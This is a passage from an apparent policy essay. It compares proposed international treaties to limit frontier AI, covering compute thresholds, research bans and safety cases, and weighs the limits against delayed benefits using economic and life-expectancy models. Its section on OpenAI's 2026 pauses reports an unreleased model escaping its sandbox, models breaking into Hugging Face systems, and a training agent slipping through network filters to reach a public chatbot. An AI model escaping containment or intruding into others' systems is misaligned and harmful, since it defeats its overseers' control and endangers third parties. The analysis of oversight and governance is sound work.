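But the trigger depends on the evaluators' judgment. Scholefield and colleagues cite the point that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country, so the parties would need to accept one another's results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, when their own government would lose most from a pause. The treaty also leaves "unacceptable" undefined, so a party could weaken it by appointing tolerant evaluators.

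### A ban on large training runs and on the research behind them

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have parties treat training runs differently according to size:

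- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, parties would prohibit the run.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an official whitelist.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, developers would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low to leave room for error and for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They point out that the naval powers accepted limits in 1922 that required them to scrap existing ships. The lower limit is about what 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, can compute in a week. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the limit by accident. Larger clusters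 would have to be in monitored facilities.

By mid-2025, there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many people had copies of those with public weights. Miotti's ban on possession would be unenforceable against those copies. Scher and colleagues instead propose forbidding anyone to train an older model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Drafters would need to add that the limit applies to the total across successive rounds of training, or a developer could avoid it by splitting the training into smaller rounds.

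The agreement also restricts research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. An international technical body would class each activity as controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which parties may not fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

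| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^24 FLOP | None in advance | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Supervised training | 10^21 to 10^24 | Above a threshold that the institutes set | 10^22 to 10^24 |
| Limit on capability | Ban on human-level AI and superintelligence | Pause if evaluators find unacceptable risk | Ban on superintelligence |
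| Limit on research | None | None | Controlled and prohibited categories |

### Who must prove what

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with frontier AI.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". A company could not meet the first condition by convincing only its own staff or one friendly regulator. The condition also gives dissenters considerable power, since the statement doesn't define "broad". Requiring public support goes beyond precaution, because people could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe, but it is defensible when everyone would bear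 the risk.

Scher and colleagues come closest to this position. While their limits lasted, no ordinary developer could get approval to go above 10^24 FLOP, whatever evidence it offered. If anyone exceeded the limits without authorisation, the parties would assume they were aiming for superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent.

The conditional treaty is less clear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause applies if the institutes "determine" that a model does pose such a risk, which puts it on the evaluators. The two wordings lead to the same result when the evidence is good, but when tests are inconclusive, a developer would have to stop under the first and could continue under the second. Negotiators could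 easily sign such a text while disagreeing about what it meant. Better wording for a precautionary treaty would allow development to continue only once the institutes are satisfied that the model poses no unacceptable risk.

One way for a developer to satisfy these limits is to make a safety case, as other dangerous industries already do. The developer identifies the hazards and presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set maximum. In the near term, a developer might argue that its model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and the developer would then have to show that the model is trustworthy or that its safeguards would hold. Researchers hope eventually to offer mathematical proofs for parts of the case, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches its conclusions.

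OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company treated full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its own development twice in 2026. The first time, it did so because one of its unreleased models had escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and because OpenAI's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's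 definition, a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covered.

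The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. During a training task, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. It resumed on 1 October and described the new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

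The Astra decision was fully precautionary because OpenAI acted on a danger it could not rule out. The September pause was closer to ordinary accident response, but it shows how a safety case can help. The company had written down an assumption, so when the assumption proved false, it had a definite reason to stop and a specific problem to fix. A review at release would have come too late because the agent got out during training.

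We can't tell much from either pause about whether a company would stop for a year. OpenAI decided when to stop and when the evidence was good enough to resume. Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't follow. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that pauses alone faces much the same problem as a state that does.

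### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A fixed cap on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. The 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974 did not loosen in this way, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of explosive energy.

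Suppose algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would take 10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP today. It matches a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP when *g*^*t* = 100, or *t* = log 100 / log *g*. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold improvement a year, which gives about 4.2 years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold improvement a year, which gives about 2.6 years.

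Parties could keep lowering the cap to compensate. The table shows how far they would have to go.

| Years from now | Threefold: what 10^24 FLOP is worth | Threefold: cap needed to stand still | Sixfold: what 10^24 FLOP is worth | Sixfold: cap needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
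| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

After five years of threefold annual progress, 16 H100s could reach the lowered cap in about three days. With sixfold annual progress, they would need a little over two hours. By then inspectors would have to watch small businesses and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

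Some of this erosion has already happened, because Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP based on the algorithms of August 2025. Sixteen months later, keeping the same margin of safety would require a cap of about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP at the threefold rate or 9 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate.

Frontier models may also take less compute to train than people thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. If, for illustration, a frontier model now takes 10^25 FLOP to train,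 a cap of 10^24 would delay an equally capable model by only 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most treaties that rely on verifying compute. That seems right about thresholds near 10^26, which many frontier models would slip under. It is less damaging to a threshold of 10^24, which would still catch a run of 10^25. A reply to the post also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

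The old rates also might not continue under a treaty. Researchers discover many improvements by running large experiments, which the cap would prevent, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But AI systems increasingly do that research, which could speed it up. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced a 7.2-fold saving in compute. A yearly review would be too slow for a discovery like that, and the parties might not learn of it until someone had used it.

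### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must restrict research as well as compute, since AI capability can grow through either. They still call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, even by a private citizen. It remains unsettled whether the US Constitution allows this.

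The objection is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Machine learning is a huge civilian field, and a method that makes training more efficient is useful to a hospital as well as to someone building superintelligence. The ban might also cover some safety research, because understanding how a model works can suggest how to improve it. Whoever decided which research was banned would have power over a great deal of ordinary science.

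The boundary is hard to draw even for people who want one. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which work improves AI capabilities, so that companies could spend less compute on it. They concluded that no definition could identify such work exactly, and that it was better to include harmless work than to miss dangerous work. They also treated activities that use little compute as negligible. That assumption is sensible for slowing down large companies, but a treaty can't make it, because one clever idea from a small team may undermine the cap.

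Enforcement is fragile for a related reason. Scher and colleagues assume that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview and for coworkers to report violations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems have begun to automate parts of their own development. If AI agents can do the forbidden research, inspectors would need to know what people are asking existing models to do, as well as watch the experts.

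A less intrusive way to slow algorithmic progress is to limit the resources that go into research without restricting its subject. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving capabilities, with outside auditors checking the figures. In their example, the share starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to set up something more durable. The cap would still need a definition like Westover and Sheffield's.

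### Limits on capability

If algorithms make FLOP a poor guide to danger, the obvious alternative is to measure dangerous capabilities directly. OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation based on capability. Scher and colleagues would also prefer capability limits, but they rejected them because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Under a treaty that relied on tests alone, developers could build a dangerous system and would only have to identify the danger afterward.

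Testing during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since abilities can emerge between tests and a model may do better with a different prompt or more time. Tillman (2026) observes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving when people give them far more compute per task than they had in training. An evaluator with a modest budget could therefore pass a model that becomes dangerous when a rich government runs it with more compute. A limit on training compute would not address this risk.

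The results are also hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can answer questions about biology is not necessarily dangerous, although one that can't is probably no help in making a biological weapon. He suggests starting with evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with the model could make a weapon, and designing tests from there. But such evidence takes time to gather, and requiring it puts the burden of proof back on those who fear the model.

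In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an intermediate option, with limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pre-training algorithms lower the loss, so they would not erode this limit as they erode a FLOP cap. But Kaplan, who welcomed the idea, noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A company could stop at the permitted loss and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning.

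### One discovery under the three designs

Suppose a team of five finds a way to use only 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. This is about the same reduction in compute as four and a half years of sixfold annual efficiency gains would bring. The team could train the model in roughly three weeks on 16 H100s.

The run is well below the cap in Miotti's treaty. The team would have to follow safeguards. The ban on human-level AI might also apply, but nobody could be sure until the model existed. The parties could lower the cap at their next annual review.

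Under the conditional treaty, the safety institutes could examine the model during training and have it paused if they had already set their threshold below 3 × 10^22. Otherwise, the treaty would give them no reason to look.

Scher and colleagues' agreement would forbid the run in advance, because the method is not on the whitelist, and would probably have forbidden the research that led to it. But the run uses 16 chips, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. If the team ignored the law, the other parties would be relying on an intelligence service or a worried colleague to find out about the run within three weeks.

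## Weighing the limits against the benefits they delay

A treaty strict enough to stop that team would also prevent any good its model might have done. How much good a limit prevents depends on which systems it covers and on whether the benefits are lost or only delayed.

### Which benefits would have to wait

By 2026, people were using general-purpose AI models to design proteins and prove mathematical theorems. Better models might, for example, develop a protein into a working cure with little help.

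Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using the models they already had but would have to wait for better ones. Miotti's ban on possession is harsher and would probably outlaw frontier models that people already use.

A limit on frontier AI need not delay the benefits of driverless cars. By 2026 Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in several American cities, and the company has reported that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. A car's software does one job, and Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for training it.

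The two groups overlap. Biologists also have specialised models for proteins, so they could do some of that work without a frontier model. But a ban on general AI research would slow the makers of specialised systems, who borrow methods from that research. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

### What a five-year delay would cost people now alive

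The largest possible benefit is an end to death from disease and ageing. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would end all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a five-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths. That is 3.7% of the 8.2 billion people alive, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3.7 percentage points.

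The exact figure is slightly lower, because people who die during the delay would have gained nothing if the AI had killed everyone anyway. If *p* is the risk without the delay and *q* the risk after it, the two options cost the same number of lives when

*p* − *q* = 3.7% × (1 − *q*)

A five-year delay would therefore have to cut a 10% risk to about 6.6%, or a 5% risk to about 1.4%. Researchers would need to remove 8% of the remaining risk each year in the first case and 23% in the second. If the risk were 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate for this century, even a delay that removed all of it could last only about six months before causing more deaths than it prevented.

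Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way in both directions. Each row below changes one thing about the original example.

| Change | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 points |
| The delay lasts one year | 0.7 |
| The delay lasts 20 years | 15 |
| AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 1.8 |
| People whom AI saves live 10 more years, while the average person has 40 left | 0.9 |
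| AI would make everyone's life twice as good but no longer | 6.3 |
| AI would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 4.2 |
| Extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, which count equally | 0.3 |

The row about ten extra years matters because counting lives gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5. Equal weight is right if AI would restore both people to youth and let them live for centuries. If AI would only cure the disease about to kill the older person, extinction is much worse per person than the delay.

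Slow clinical trials don't reduce the number of deaths that a delay would eventually cause. If AI took 20 years to end all deaths, a five-year delay would move the whole schedule back by five years and still lead to 300 million additional deaths, though they would come later and among different people.

The delay in this calculation is how long the benefits are postponed, which could be much shorter than the life of the treaty. If better algorithms overcome a fixed cap on compute in two years, the cap postpones the benefits by two years, however long it stays in force, and gives safety researchers only two more years to work.

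### How much risk faster growth is worth

The break-even calculation ignores money. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put it at the centre. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that society can run a powerful AI for *T* years. Each year, consumption per person grows at the rate *g*, and there is a chance *δ* that everyone dies. After *T* years consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). A planner who maximises expected welfare should run the AI until

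*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the United States it is about 6, since people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. The planner keeps going while *g*/*δ* is higher than *v*. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less.

How fast *v* rises depends on risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a risk figure he describes as made up, so *g*/*δ* is 10. If *γ* is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%,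 *g*/*δ* is 5, and the planner shuts the AI down at once for either value of *γ*.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
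| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because money can improve a life only up to a point. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which economic growth raises the danger. Halving the death rate, however, raises the acceptable risk about sixfold when *γ* is 2, because longer lives offset the danger of death. The economic case against a limit therefore depends mostly on the medical benefits AI might bring.

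Jones finds that caring more about future generations makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

That second result is weak evidence against a treaty, because the planner in this model can only adopt the AI now or never. Someone who cares equally about every generation would lose very little if the longer lives came five years later, and the wait might make the AI safer. Jones lists the option to wait among the model's omissions and says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. The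 corrected version shows that some pauses are worth taking.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, models how delaying superintelligence would affect life expectancy. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone, *x*, satisfied (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means a risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

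The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. For a choice of dates, Bostrom calculates the years of life people can expect if the launch comes after *t* years:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at the rate *r* as safety research advances. The best waiting time is

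*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero, if this comes out negative.

The waits below, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assume that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
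| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years lose some of their value | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner. The last row uses Bostrom's version of risk aversion, which applies to years of life, whereas Jones's applies to consumption.

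Slow safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's basic model, if research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice would be to launch at once even at a risk of 50%, because waiting would gain so little. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, die each year. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the population. Forty years is a fair estimate of how long people have left, but most of them will die towards the end of that time, and a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. With a rate of 0.75%, the formula's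 recommended wait for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because people would age while they waited. Even with the lower death rate, the formula recommends no wait at a 20% risk if safety research progresses by only 1% a year.

Leaving out future people also shortens the waits. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. He says that the 2026 paper does not settle which date is best all things considered. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than is right for humanity. This is a reason to doubt that heads of government, many of whom are old, would choose the date that is best for everyone.

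### Whether slowing down is itself dangerous

Future people are usually the reason for caution, but two economists have argued that concern for them should often favour speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world where existing technology already carries some danger. If the yearly risk of catastrophe at technology level *A* is *δ*(*A*), the chance that humanity survives forever is

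*S* = e^(−*X*), where *X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

*X* is the total risk over all future history, and *Ȧ* is the speed of technological progress. Since *Ȧ* is in the denominator, faster progress means less time spent at each dangerous level of technology. If technology stopped for good at a level with any danger, *X* would be infinite and catastrophe certain.

Faster development cannot by itself secure humanity's survival unless the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because richer societies spend more on safety. In their main model, the risk first rises with technology and then falls as people give up more consumption to reduce it. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. A lower discount rate, like greater wealth, makes people willing to spend more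 to protect the future.

The gain from speed is modest in their own example. With a yearly risk of 0.1% today, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, stopping all technology for five years would lower it by about 0.3 points. A treaty that made the arrival of superintelligence even 1% less likely to end in extinction would more than make up for that. If the yearly risk today were 1%, the five-year stop would reduce the chance of survival by about ten times as much in relative terms, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

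The model also applies poorly to a limit on AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove their result for a speed-up of all technology at once, and they say that delaying dangerous technologies while advancing protective ones may work better. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of other technology, and speeding up that other technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. A limit on frontier AI that lets vaccines and AI safety research advance is closer to that example than to a general standstill.

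Their result is also less clear if the danger comes from building each new system rather than from living with existing ones. If a system is equally risky to build now or later, delay changes only the date of any catastrophe, unless people use the time to make the system safer. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter doubted that speeding through the dangerous period would work if the peak risk was as high as it might be for AI. The commenter preferred to lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety.

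The philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model made consumption the source of danger, when new technology is a more plausible one, according to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem. Their December 2025 revision concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high. This argues strongly against a permanent halt but only weakly against a temporary limit.

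### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

A temporary limit can leave the world in more danger when it ends. If companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms while a treaty caps training, the first developer to train without the cap could make a sudden leap in AI capability. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. People would also have missed the chance to learn from the weaker systems that would otherwise have come first.

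The leap could be very large. In Gan's model, the supply of compute doubles every six months, so it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. It would probably grow more slowly under a real treaty because companies would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still want them to run existing models for customers.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that the same growth could also reduce the downside of a pause. Suppose a company normally uses half its compute to make its models more capable. If it starts a year late, when it has four times as much compute, it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of that compute. It can use the rest for safety research without falling further behind.

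In Gan's main scenario, a company spends all its compute on safety research and then repeats its original development path, at most 12 months behind schedule. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, a company can keep the danger below the same monthly ceiling by doing only safety research for seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1%.

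These numbers are the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan's model also includes rivals only as a reason for the deadline. A treaty would have to permit large amounts of compute for safety research, and a state could break the treaty by using the same chips for forbidden training. Negotiators could reduce the danger of a leap by restricting chip production, or by raising the cap in small steps, as Finke (2026) envisages in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke adds that the more a government expects to gain from AI, the more it matters that the limits loosen when the danger has passed.

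### Who pays for the delay

People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that they also have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for a safer one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch than one that weights everyone equally. Bostrom acknowledges that many people are less selfish than this reasoning assumes. Concern for others could favor either waiting or hurrying, since a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry for hers.

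In Jones's model, rich and poor people might judge the same treaty very differently. With *γ* at 2, the value of a year of life is *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the US average. If AI brings 10% growth (*g*) and a 2% yearly risk of extinction (*δ*), then *g*/*δ* is 5, and people should want to stop once their *v* exceeds that. The average American has a *v* of 6 and should want to stop at once. Someone who consumes half as much has a *v* of 2.5 and should want to keep going for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%.

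This assumes that the poorer person's income grows as fast as everyone else's, which is not guaranteed. Extinction would affect every country, but the profits of frontier AI would go first to the companies that build it and the states that tax them. A poor country might therefore face the full risk for a small share of the gain. Its government could reasonably support a limit, or demand a larger share in exchange for agreeing not to have one.

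Investors would lose money on companies and data centres whose value depends on continued AI progress. Because their loss is financial, governments could compensate investors more easily than patients. Investors are also better placed than patients to lobby against a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean the United States giving up its technological lead. Money can't easily replace that lead.

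Scher and colleagues suggest offsetting some of these losses by giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For many poorer states, cheap access to existing models might be worth more over five years than a better model that few of their citizens could afford. Sharing would also save some lives during the delay, since many people die for lack of treatments that already exist. It would not help patients whose diseases only a more capable system could cure.

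### The case that delay is the greater danger

People can oppose a limit without believing that AI is safe. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery feels safe on any given day but is eventually fatal. Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing will kill everyone now alive.

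The comparison with surgery works for people who care only about how long they live. But a failed operation kills one patient, while a failed launch of superintelligence would kill everyone. Jones notes that the models treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people find the chance of extinction much worse. The patient also consents to the operation, whereas a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for billions of people without asking them.

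A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper complained that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom answered that the interests of existing people are one part of a fuller moral view and deserve study on their own. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and feared dying in an AI catastrophe before reaching 65.

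A more practical objection is that governments would run a pause badly, and Bostrom describes several ways this could happen. If they paused too early and nothing went wrong, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where outsiders see less of it. A worldwide ban could avoid that exemption, but it would leave no country to continue the work, so a temporary ban could become permanent. The system enforcing the ban might also become a tool of global tyranny.

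Some of these dangers are objections to particular clauses more than to limits in general. A treaty could cover armies, as Miotti's does, and could expire on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it. Another common fear is that China would gain superintelligence first and use it to impose authoritarian rule. Aschenbrenner has stressed this danger, according to *AI acceleration*, an article in a pro-growth newsletter. It is a powerful reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that also binds China. The danger of a permanent ban is harder to remove, because the features that stop one state from undoing a treaty could also stop the parties from ending it.

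Bostrom's main disagreement with the treaties is about timing. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system and can use its abilities to study it. In a more detailed version of his model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop developers long before they had such a system to study.

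Bostrom's plan depends on most of the danger coming when a system is released. If a system could escape or seize control while its developers were training or testing it, they would already have taken the risk by the time the pause began. Developers would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, and then stop with rivals close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that any lead the front-runner has in AI is only a few months, so a company or country has little room to pause alone. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

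## Bringing in the states whose absence would defeat the agreement

A joint American and Chinese suspension would protect the world only while both governments kept to it and no third state could build what they had given up. Nobody can order a state to sign a treaty, so drafters have to find terms a reluctant government would accept.

Treaties that protect everybody usually suffer from free riding, in which a state benefits from other states' efforts without contributing. For example, a country that keeps burning coal while its neighbours cut back gets cheap electricity and also benefits from slightly less warming.

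If the danger is an AI system that escapes human control, the world is only about as safe as the least cautious state capable of building frontier AI makes it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A state with no prospect of building frontier AI can free-ride by refusing to pay for inspectors, but this would put nobody in much danger. A capable state that races might gain an advantage the others have given up, but it would also suffer in any catastrophe it caused. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks that catastrophe is.

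### A game between two capable states

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gains 10 and the other loses 10, because its rival now dominates it. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning, which averages out at 0. But if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves each state with −100 instead. All these numbers are invented. A's expected results are:

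| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | −10 − 90*p* |
| A races | 10 − 110*p* | −100*p* |

If its rival holds back, A does better by racing only if 10 − 110*p* is more than 4, which means that *p* is below 6/110, or about 5.5%. If the rival races, racing is always better for A, by 10 × (1 − *p*), because the world already faces the risk of catastrophe and racing gives A a chance of winning.

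Below 5.5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state races no matter what the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not stop them, because each would gain by breaking it even if the other kept its word.

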